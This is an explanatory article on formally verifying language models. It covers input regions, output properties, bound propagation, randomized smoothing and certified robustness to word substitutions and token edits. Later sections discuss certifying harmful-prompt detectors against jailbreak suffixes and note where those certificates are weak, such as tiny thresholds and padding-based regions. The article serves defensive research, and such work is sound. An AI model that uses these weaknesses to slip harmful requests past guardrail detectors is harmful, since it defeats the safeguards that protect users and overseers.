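# Input Regions and Output Properties in the Formal Verification of Language Models

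## What a verifier must be told about a language model

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing is weaker because it checks only some of those inputs, and it can miss failures even in small networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran a standard search for the most damaging small change to the pixels of a handwritten eight, using 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image from that search as an eight, but an exhaustive search over changes of the same size found an image that it classified as a two.

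A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives probabilities for how the text continues, and its deployers may want proofs about its behavior. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a chatbot that several proposed laws would require to disclose that it is not human whenever a user asks. Users could ask this in countless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?", and a proof would have to cover them all. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, needs mathematical definitions of both the set of questions and the condition on the answer, and researchers disagree about how to supply either.

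### The form of a query

In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write every query in one form:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Here f is the network. X is the input region, the set of inputs that the claimed guarantee covers, and Y is the output property, the condition that the output must meet for every input in X. A certificate is either a proof that the property holds over the region or a statistical bound to that effect with a stated confidence.

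The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example. Let f(x) = x, let the region be all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and let the property be that the output is at least 1. The claim is false, because x = 0.99 lies in the region and gives 0.99. One such counterexample refutes a query, whereas a proof has to account for every point of the region, usually infinitely many. Many verifiers therefore search for a counterexample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem as a search for an input that satisfies both the input condition and an *unsafe* output condition, and the verifier answers that the property holds only if no such input exists.

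This form became established in work on image classifiers. The region X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε} is a box around a given image x₀, containing every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The classifier outputs one score per class, and Y requires the correct class to score higher than all the others.

Both choices are easy. Pixel values are numbers, so distance has an obvious meaning, and every point of the box is itself an image. If ε is small, a person sees the same picture throughout the box, so the right answer for x₀ is right everywhere in it. The box doesn't need to include every picture of an eight, as long as everything in it is one. Y is easy to choose because the scores are the classifier's entire output and its user wants the right class to score highest. The box and the score condition both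 reduce to linear inequalities, which suits the algorithms.

### How a verifier answers

A verifier reports that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. They call it complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, but *Vehicle* (2022) notes that when it fails to find a proof, the user does not know whether a counterexample exists.

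Complete methods require a great deal of computation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote that they knew of no complete method that had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. For larger networks, researchers have turned to methods that give up either completeness or certainty.

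Bound propagation gives up completeness. It computes a guaranteed range for each layer's values from the ranges of the layer before, starting from the input region. Take two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each free to move by 0.1, and one linear layer:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂
z₂ = x₁ − x₂

Gowal and colleagues pass a box through such a layer by tracking its centre and radius. The centre goes through as an ordinary input would, which gives z₁ = 0.8 and z₂ = 0.2. The radius goes through using the absolute values of the weights, which gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for z₁ and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for z₂. So z₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and z₂ between 0 and 0.4. The next operation, a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. Neither range changes here, because neither contains negative numbers. The first output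 is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.4, so a property requiring the first to exceed the second would hold over the whole box.

Now suppose the inputs can move by 0.2. The range of z₁ becomes 0.2 to 1.4 and that of z₂ becomes −0.2 to 0.6, which the ReLU cuts to 0 to 0.6. In the worst case these ranges allow, the first output is 0.2 and the second is 0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The property is still true, because the first output always exceeds the second by at least 0.2. The first output reaches 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where the second output is zero. The ranges omit the fact that both outputs depend on the same two inputs, and in a deep network the resulting imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

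Training can make up for some of this. Gowal and colleagues included the worst-case scores in the training objective, so the network learned weights that kept the crude ranges fairly tight. The verified error was 2.23% on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 67.96% on small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs and needs no assumptions about the network itself. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. A small shift of the input can change the class frequencies only by a limited amount, so when one class has a clear majority, a formula gives a radius within which the returned class cannot change. This certificate covers the averaged classifier rather than the original network, and it has a small, stated chance of being wrong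 because the frequencies are estimated from samples.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of Euclidean length below 0.5, enough to move a single pixel value through half its range. At the time, no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet. A statistical verifier is not sound by a strict definition, because it can be wrong. Casadio and colleagues put the usual error probability at 0.01%, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the term "probably sound".

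Software can also implement a verification algorithm incorrectly. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which exposes any verifier that reports those properties as proven. Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, and the two can give different results near a decision boundary. The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so its organisers have to decide what counts as wrong. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe checking each counterexample on one fixed software setup. They acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle them.

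### From a string to a sampled response

Today's language models are transformers, which process text in several steps. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out these steps as pseudocode. A verification query's input region and output property could each be defined at almost any of them.

The user types a string of characters. A region at this level might contain every version of the string with one typing error. A program called a tokeniser then splits the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually common pieces of words such as "ing" or "pre", and replaces each token with its index number. A string can often be split in more than one way. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the standard split of a text with their accuracy on randomly sampled splits of the same text, and treats the model as beginning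 after the tokeniser. The set of all splits of one unchanged string is therefore another possible region.

A region can also be defined over token sequences, as a set of alternative sequences. As with images, the region usually contains every sequence x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from the original is at most ε, but this requires choosing d. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes surface distances between tokens, such as the number of substitutions, from a semantic distance, which compares vectors that a separate model assigns to the two texts. Different models can give different semantic distances for the same two texts, especially in specialised fields, so the region depends on the model used.

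The other difficulty is the region's size. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, consider the region of all token sequences up to length n, which grows exponentially with n. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens. A sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the region's size. They conclude that a usable region needs structure that lets a verifier treat many texts at once.

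The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and typically adds a vector for the token's position. Arithmetic is possible on these vectors, so a verifier can draw a box around an embedding as it would around an image. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens. The two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in their most different coordinate, and for half of the tokens the nearest neighbour is at least 0.106 away. The certified radius is only 0.001, so the box contains no other token's embedding, and the certificate covers one real text and surrounding vectors that no typed input produces. The paper therefore presents the certificate as protection against attacks that alter the vectors directly. Casadio and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap, meaning the mismatch between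 a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent.

The embeddings pass through the model's layers, each of which produces new vectors, and a region can be defined on those vectors too. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) study guardrail classifiers, the filters that flag harmful prompts before a chatbot answers them. They argue that token space has no equivalent of the box used for images, so they collect the last-layer vectors of 10,000 harmful prompts, draw boxes around them, and check whether the filter flags every point inside. Only a linear step and a monotone function follow that layer, so the lowest score in a box can be computed exactly and quickly. For each coordinate, they take the end of the box that gives the smaller product with its weight, then add up the products. If the lowest score is negative, the filter misses some point in the box,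 but that point is a last-layer vector and cannot be turned back into a readable prompt.

At the output, the model turns its last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This next-token distribution is the closest counterpart to an image classifier's output. The property that the token *yes* outranks the token *no* is again a linear inequality on the scores. Classifiers built on language models, such as spam filters, choose from a short list of labels, so the form of property used for image classifiers applies to them unchanged.

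A chatbot draws one token at random from the model's distribution over next tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. A bound computed at temperature 1 may not hold for a service that runs the same model at another temperature.

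For a fixed prompt, f(x) is a distribution over texts, so "f(x) lies in Y" needs a new meaning. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) observe that existing verifiers handle deterministic networks and cannot handle random choice repeated token after token. They replace Y with an oracle, a deterministic test that a finished text either passes or fails, and compute an interval for the total probability of the responses that pass. The user then compares this interval with a threshold. An oracle can be a search for a forbidden string, a program that scans code for security flaws, or a judge, meaning an oracle that is itself a trained model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantee is relative to the oracle the user picks. Their basic query also fixes a single prompt, so the input region is one text.

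### Three families of region

Most of the input regions that researchers have tried on language models belong to three families. The first is defined by token changes. It includes the substitution set, which contains all texts made by replacing tokens with alternatives from a fixed list, and the edit budget, which limits how many tokens or characters may differ but not what replaces them. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) shows how to apply bound propagation to such a region by enclosing the embeddings of the substituted texts in a single shape, then passing ranges through the network. The second family is the norm ball, which contains all vectors within a fixed distance of a given embedding. The third is the paraphrase region, a geometric shape that Casadio and colleagues and others draw around the embeddings of a sentence and its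 rewordings. The boxes of Kezins and colleagues are similar, but are built from many harmful prompts instead of one sentence.

The value of a certificate over any of these regions depends on which texts the region contains and which output properties can be stated in a form that a verifier can check.

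## Certifying over listed word substitutions

In 2019 two groups published the first certificates for neural text classifiers, both using a substitution set as the input region. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan et al., 2019) covers film reviews and sentence pairs. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth et al., 2019) covers news articles and sentences from film reviews. Both groups used the same output property as for images, that the correct label must score highest whichever listed words are swapped in.

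Listed word substitutions easily change the predictions of ordinary classifiers. One of Jia and colleagues' models labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than..." negative, then switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

One advantage of a list is that every member of the region is a text someone could type, which is untrue of most points in a box around an embedding. Readers can also check the list, see that it allows "movies" for "films", and remove bad pairs (the 2019 lists contained some, such as "toughest" for "worst"). The guarantee also covers every combination of swaps, which are far too many to test.

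### The set and its size

Write a text as x = x₁, …, x_L, and let S(x, i) be the list of words allowed at position i, including the original word xᵢ. The region is

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every i }.

The number of texts in the input region is the product of the lengths of the substitution lists. Twenty words with four choices each give 4²⁰, or about a trillion, texts. For the film reviews in IMDB, a standard collection, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ texts per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A classifier processing a million texts a second would need about 10¹⁷ years for the median review.

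Huang and colleagues also used lists, but let at most r words or characters change at once, which keeps the region much smaller. Among their film-review sentences, the largest synonym region had 49 texts at r = 1, 674 at r = 2 and 5,136 at r = 3. The largest region for typing errors had 1,436,026 texts at r = 3. A computer can try every text in regions of this size, and they later did this to get an exact answer to compare with other methods.

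Jia and colleagues built each word's substitution list from its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, dropping neighbours beyond a distance cutoff. At test time they also dropped a substitute if a language model assigned the surrounding words a much lower probability with it than with the original word. They fixed the lists from the original text and allowed only one swap per position. Earlier attacks had let a word change repeatedly, so its meaning could drift and the region had no clear boundary. Huang and colleagues took synonyms from a paraphrase database, keeping only those with the same part of speech as the original word. For typing errors, they allowed each character one alternative, an adjacent key on an American keyboard.

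If a model treated all synonyms as the same word, no listed substitution could change its answer, but it would also treat some words with opposite meanings as the same. Jia and colleagues checked what this would do to a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Because synonyms form chains, merging every chain put 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model could no longer tell a good review from a bad one, so the certificate has to come from calculating bounds.

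### From a word list to a box or a simplex

Bound propagation needs ranges of numbers, so the verifier must first turn a list of words into a shape in embedding space. Jia and colleagues used the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the words allowed at a position. For each coordinate j, with φ(w) the embedding of word w, the ends of the range are

lowerᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and upperᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

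Suppose the allowed words are "great", "good" and "fine", with two-number embeddings (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). The smallest box containing these embeddings runs from 0.2 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the second. It includes the corner (0.2, 0.2), which is not the embedding of any word. If the model's score is the sum of the two numbers, the words score 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1, and the corner scores 0.4. Every word on the list therefore satisfies a property requiring a score above 1, but a verifier that uses the box returns "unknown" because the box includes points that violate the property.

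The verifier is still sound because the box contains every listed word, so a proof over the box is also a proof over the list. However, the verifier misses some proofs. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a small trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier constructs the box, so that training could move synonyms into an arrangement that a box fits well. On development data, their best convolutional network (a network that scans short stretches of text with the same set of weights) reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy without this layer, while a comparable network with the layer reached 72.5%.

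Huang and colleagues argued that a box fits their region poorly because it would include sentences in which every word had changed at once. They used a simplex instead, which is the shape spanned by a set of corner points, as a triangle is spanned by three. For r = 1, the corners are the embeddings of the original sentence and all its one-swap variants. A linear function on a simplex takes its highest and lowest values at corners, so the verifier runs each corner through the first layer and records the extremes. In the example above, this gives the exact score range, 1.1 to 1.4. From the second layer on, the method uses boxes.

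For larger r they moved every corner r times as far from the original. To see why this is enough, let x₀ be the original embedding and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes caused by swaps at two different positions. The sentence with both swaps satisfies

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂),

so it lies halfway between two of the stretched corners. The same averaging works for any r. The number of corners stays the same as r grows, whereas the number of sentences explodes. But the stretched corners themselves lie beyond the embedding of any substitute word, so this enclosure also contains many points that correspond to no sentence.

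The ranges then go through the network layer by layer, as they do for images. Jia and colleagues had to add rules for two operations that language networks use heavily. One is multiplying two uncertain numbers, where the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of the numbers' endpoints. The other is softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the others are at the bottom. With two scores that each range from 0 to 1, each weight ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73. The upper ends add up to 1.46, although the actual weights always add up to 1. The rule is sound, but it further loosens the ranges passed to later layers.

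### What the 2019 experiments found

Jia and colleagues tested three small networks on IMDB: one that averages word vectors, a convolutional network, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. They also tested two networks on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words could be substituted only in the second sentence. One of these two networks used attention, the operation on which transformers are built.

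True accuracy over the whole region was infeasible to compute, so two measurements were used to bound it. Accuracy on the harmful swaps found by a search algorithm is an upper bound. Certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which bound propagation proves that the model predicts the correct label over the whole region, is a lower bound.

The normally trained convolutional network classified 89% of IMDB reviews correctly as written and 7.9% under the search, with a certified accuracy of 0.1%. Adding four randomly altered copies of every training text raised accuracy under the search to 35.2%, with 0.3% certified. Certified training, which adds the worst-case loss from the bounds to the training objective, gave 75.0% under the search and 74.2% certified, so that network's true accuracy against the listed substitutions lies between those two figures. The near-zero certified figures for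 the other networks are harder to interpret, because bounds are loose on networks that were not trained to have tight ones.

Certified training lowered clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered texts, from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, it lowered the clean accuracy of a network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence from 83% to 79%, with 72.7% certified. Training on random copies came much closer to certified training there, with 68.5% accuracy under the search, probably because the sentences are short and a few copies cover more of the region. Certified training took two to four times as long as normal training, but checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

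Jia and colleagues also deleted from the reviews every word missing from the list's vocabulary. Those words have no substitutes, so a model could otherwise earn certificates by relying on them alone.

Huang and colleagues used shallow convolutional networks to compare certified training with adversarial training, a common defence that searches for a damaging variant of each text and trains on that too. The results below are for film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with up to three changes. "Attack" is accuracy against HotFlip, a search method that adversarial training also used, and "all" is accuracy when the network must be right on every text in the region, checked one by one.

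| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: attack | Typos: all | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: attack | Synonyms: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random copies | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

An adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy when HotFlip searched for typing errors that would fool it, but only 25.8% when an exhaustive check tried every typing error in the region. The network had learned to resist HotFlip but not the rest of the region. For example, HotFlip failed to fool a classifier on "you've seen them a million times", but the exhaustive check found that misspelling "seen" as "sern" flipped its prediction. The certified network had the same accuracy on both tests.

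The results in the synonym columns are weaker evidence for certification. Those regions are small, HotFlip finds most of the failures, and certified training gains only 1.9 points over adversarial training on the exhaustive check while losing 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Proofs become more useful as the region grows, and exhaustive checking was already impractical at four typing errors per sentence.

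### Why the bounds failed on BERT

Huang and colleagues warned that their networks had few layers and that the bounds would probably loosen with depth. The base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that soon became the standard starting point for text classifiers, has twelve layers. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried interval bounds on BERT and reported the result as "N.A.", explaining that the ranges grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use. If each layer doubled the width of the ranges, twelve layers would multiply it by 4,096, and a verifier would be unable to rule out any label.

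A second obstacle, which Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) point out in *SAFER*, is that the 2019 synonym methods start from one vector per word, whereas BERT takes pieces of words as input. Two synonyms may split into different numbers of pieces, in which case their embeddings no longer line up position by position and cannot be enclosed in a single box.

### Smoothing over synonym lists

Ye and colleagues kept the substitution set and replaced bound propagation with randomized smoothing. Each word has a list of synonyms that an attacker may choose from and a larger pool that the method samples from. The smoothed classifier replaces each word with a random member of its pool and classifies the result, repeats this 5,000 times, and returns the most common label. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on BERT.

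The proof depends on how much the pools overlap. If an attacker replaces x with a synonym x′, the random draws change only to the extent that the pools of x and x′ differ. For each word, let q be the smallest share of its pool that it has in common with the pool of any of its synonyms. Then no combination of swaps can change the frequency of any label by more than

Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L).

The top label is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than 2Q, plus about 0.05 for sampling error when there are two labels. If two words in a review have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have an overlap of 1, Q is 0.19 and the lead must exceed 0.38 plus the sampling allowance. If 200 words each had an overlap of 0.99, Q would be about 0.87, and no lead could be large enough. The method therefore needs most words to share their whole pool with their synonyms.

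Ye and colleagues built these pools by following chains of synonyms. If a chain contains fewer than K words, every word in it gets the whole chain as its pool and the overlap is exactly 1. Words in longer chains get their K nearest members. Larger pools include less closely related words, which brings back a mild form of the problem that Jia and colleagues found when they merged synonyms. With a convolutional network on IMDB, K = 20 gave 88.47% clean and 65.58% certified accuracy. K = 100 gave 88.09% and 81.16%, and K = 1,000 gave 67.54% and 65.13%.

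With BERT and K = 100, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on the same task but 20.1% under a synonym attack. Certified accuracy was far lower on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels. It was 24.92% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for the method of Jia and colleagues.

The 87.35% depends heavily on the word list. Ye and colleagues built their own list. Zhao and colleagues later ran the same method on the lists of Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter, and certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20%, barely above the 68.60% that interval bounds gave on a small convolutional network. Zhao and colleagues also required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, but the lists probably explain most of the drop. Certified accuracies over different lists are not comparable, though papers in this area often present them as if they were.

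The method of Zhao and colleagues divides the work between the two techniques. They start from the idea that classifiers pick up incidental features, such as the jargon of professional critics, who may also tend to write harsher reviews, and that averaging over noise removes the influence of such features. In practice, a shallow convolutional encoder first turns the text into a vector, and interval bounds give the greatest distance D that any listed substitutions can move that vector. The bounds stay fairly tight because the encoder is shallow. The method then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the vector many times and passes each noisy copy to BERT through a small decoder. If the top label appears with frequency at least p, it cannot change within a distance

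R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For σ = 1 and p = 0.99, R is about 2.33. The text is certified if D is at most R, and training pushes D below R.

With the word lists of Jia and colleagues, the method of Zhao and colleagues certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, compared with 80.63% on Yelp for smoothing over synonym pools. Zhao and colleagues also report that smoothing over synonym pools cut clean accuracy from 96% to 82% as the noise increased, while their own method lost much less. The certificate covers a new system whose encoder had to be trained for the purpose using the word lists, so it does not apply to an existing BERT classifier.

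### What researchers use now

Interval bounds over word lists are now mostly a baseline. Research on certifying over word lists continues, but on small classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains networks to have small limits on how fast their outputs can change with their inputs, and extends the approach to S4, a sequence model without attention. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on how fast that rate can change. They derive these limits only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than the earlier method.

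The source of that gain is unclear. Bouri and colleagues bound the change in an output with a linear term plus a quadratic one, but they define the linear term with a slope limit that holds everywhere in the input domain. If the domain is a box, the linear term is already a valid bound and the quadratic term can only loosen it. The improvement more likely comes from training smoother networks than from a sharper proof. They also repeat the common complaint that interval bounds are slow, but Jia and colleagues needed five seconds for 1,000 reviews, which suggests that the real problem is looseness, at least at test time. Their more serious complaint is that many of these defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic.

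*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which seeks formal fairness certificates for language models, still treats checking all synonym substitutions as computationally infeasible, especially for long texts.

Researchers mostly use smoothing to certify large language models, because it needs no access to a model's internals. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for that reason and treats synonym smoothing as one of several older variants. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) still draws random replacements from synonym lists to certify a large language model, but its certificate covers every text that differs from the original in at most a certain number of words, whether or not the new words are on the lists.

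## Certifying any change of up to a few tokens

A certificate over a word list gives no protection against an attacker who uses a word that isn't on the list. An edit budget allows any replacement, so nobody has to compile a list, defend its synonyms or guess which words an attacker will choose. However, the region also contains edits that change the text's meaning.

The attacker is also easier to describe when they don't need to hide their changes. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a film review has to keep the review readable, so a list of synonyms reasonably represents their options. But an attacker who wants a chatbot to answer a harmful request can add gibberish to it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that such an attacker has no reason to be subtle, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

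Most certificates for edit budgets come from randomized smoothing. Because this method treats the model as a black box, it can certify models such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish.

### Counting the changes

For two token sequences of equal length, the ℓ0 distance is the number of positions at which they differ. The input region for a budget of d is

B(x) = { x′ : x′ has the same length as x and differs from it in at most d positions }.

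With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token text has about 4.8 × 10¹¹ variants that differ from it in exactly two positions. The certified radius of a text is the largest d for which a verifier can prove that the output property holds for every variant that differs in at most d positions.

The ℓ0 distance does not cover insertions or deletions. One extra word at the start of a text shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. The Levenshtein distance, which does cover these edits, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Researchers usually count it in characters, so "robot" and "robt" are at distance 1.

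A third region contains every text P + S, where P is the original prompt and S is a suffix of at most d tokens. There are about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, but the region is much easier to certify than its size suggests because every text in it keeps P intact.

Budgets in tokens also depend on how the tokeniser splits the string. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* gives the example of "revolution", which a vocabulary might allow as a single token, as the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or as ten single letters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with string length. A small change to the string can alter the standard split. If a typing error turns "revolution" from one token into four, the new sequence is longer than the original and lies outside the ℓ0 region around it for every d. Budgets in characters avoid this problem because they apply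 before the tokeniser runs.

### The masking certificate

The simplest black-box certificate for the ℓ0 region hides tokens at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives it for a detector f, a model that scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The method makes many copies of a prompt x and, in each copy, independently replaces each token by a blank symbol with probability β. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of f over all such copies, and p_A denotes its value on the original prompt.

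Suppose x′ differs from x in d positions. The blanks cover all d of them with probability β^d. The blanked versions of x and x′ are then identical, so f gives both the same score.

Now split g(x) into two parts. Copies in which some differing position stays visible occur with probability 1 − β^d, and since no score exceeds 1, they contribute at most 1 − β^d to the average. The copies that hide every difference must contribute the rest, which is at least p_A − (1 − β^d). They contribute exactly the same amount to g(x′), and the other copies of x′ cannot contribute less than zero. So

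g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

If the detector flags every prompt whose smoothed score is at least a threshold τ, then it is sure to flag x′ whenever the right-hand side is at least τ.

With β = 0.9, p_A = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, five changes give β^d = 0.590, so the smoothed score is at least 0.95 − 0.410 = 0.540 and the certificate holds. Six changes give β^d = 0.531, and the bound drops to 0.481, below the threshold. The certified radius is therefore 5, and even p_A = 1 would raise it only to 6.

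The counting is the same as in smoothing over synonym pools. Each changed token has an overlap of β with its replacement and each unchanged token an overlap of 1, so the formula does not depend on the length of the text. The verifier again estimates p_A from samples, so the certificate is statistical.

This bound is the tightest possible given only p_A. Suppose a detector gives zero to any copy in which a changed token is visible, and its only errors on the original prompt are on copies that hide all d positions. Its smoothed score on x′ then equals the bound exactly. Since p_A alone can't rule out such a detector, certifying a larger radius requires information about the network itself.

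The worked example's β = 0.9 is a problem because it hides nine tokens in ten. "How do I pick a lock" has six words, and all six are hidden in 53% of its copies. A detector that gives blank text a score of zero can't average more than 0.47 on this prompt, so it can't reach a p_A of 0.95. More generally, let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal would take away the harmful meaning. If the detector scores zero once those tokens are gone, p_A is at most 1 − β^K. A p_A of 0.95 at β = 0.9 then requires K to be at least 29, which means that the prompt must express its harmful content many times over.

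Hiding most of a text also makes models much worse at other tasks. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to cope with missing tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, it scored 68.3% with 90% of the tokens available and 34.2% with 10%.

### Certified radii on large detectors

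*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* uses much weaker noise, altering each token with probability 0.1. It turns GPT-4o into a detector by changing the system prompt, then computes certificates for 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, using a million noisy copies of each prompt for 99% confidence. GPT-4o's average certified radius was 2.02 tokens when the noise replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and 2.00 when it masked them. Llama-3-8B reached 1.54 and 1.82 respectively, and Vicuna-7B, a smaller open model, reached about 1. For the same p_A, random replacement never certifies less than masking at these noise levels, and the two converge as the vocabulary grows.

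These radii depend on a threshold of only 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. A prompt counts as harmful even if only about one altered copy in 22,000 gets a score of 1 and the rest get zero. The threshold has to be this low because of the bound. At β = 0.1, two changes leave a guarantee of at most 0.1² = 0.01, even if the detector scored every copy of the original prompt correctly. In six representative configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

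A low threshold risks blocking harmless prompts. The researchers calibrated theirs on ordinary chatbot questions and acknowledge that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate, so it remains unclear how often the detector would block ordinary users. The radius of 2.02 is close to the largest useful radius for prompts this short, since by the researchers' own annotations about three changes are enough to remove the harmful meaning.

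The second headline figure, an average radius of 6.41 for a Llama-3-8B detector, applies to a different region. The researchers appended 20 copies of a padding string to each prompt, kept the first ten tokens fixed, and replaced each later token with probability 0.25. The radius counts substitutions among these later tokens, including the padding. It does not guarantee that the detector withstands every six-token suffix or edits to the first ten tokens.

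This figure depends mostly on the settings. With masking, a perfect detector's guaranteed score is β^d after d changes. At β = 0.25, this stays above the threshold up to d = 7, so the maximum radius for any detector is 7, and the masked Llama detector averaged 6.57. At β = 0.5, the maximum is 14 and the average was 12.35. At β = 1, the noise removes everything after the tenth token, so the detector's score can no longer change and the radius is infinite.

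Longer prompts can have a larger certified radius if they repeat the request. The researchers repeated each AdvBench request up to five times and certified robustness to changes anywhere in the text, masking a quarter of the tokens. The average radius for Llama-3-8B rose from 1.44 for a single request to 6.84 for five, because a complete copy of the important words became more likely to survive the masking. Natural long prompts rarely repeat a request this way, so they may not gain as much.

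### Hiding a fixed number of tokens

Two recent methods hide a fixed share of the text instead of deciding separately for each token. If a text has n tokens and s of them stay visible, the chance that none of d changed tokens is visible is

ρ = C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. This plays the role of β^d. With 20 tokens, 10 of them visible and 2 changed, ρ is 0.24. An attacker can take up to 1 − ρ from the top label's frequency and give the same amount to the runner-up, so the top label is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

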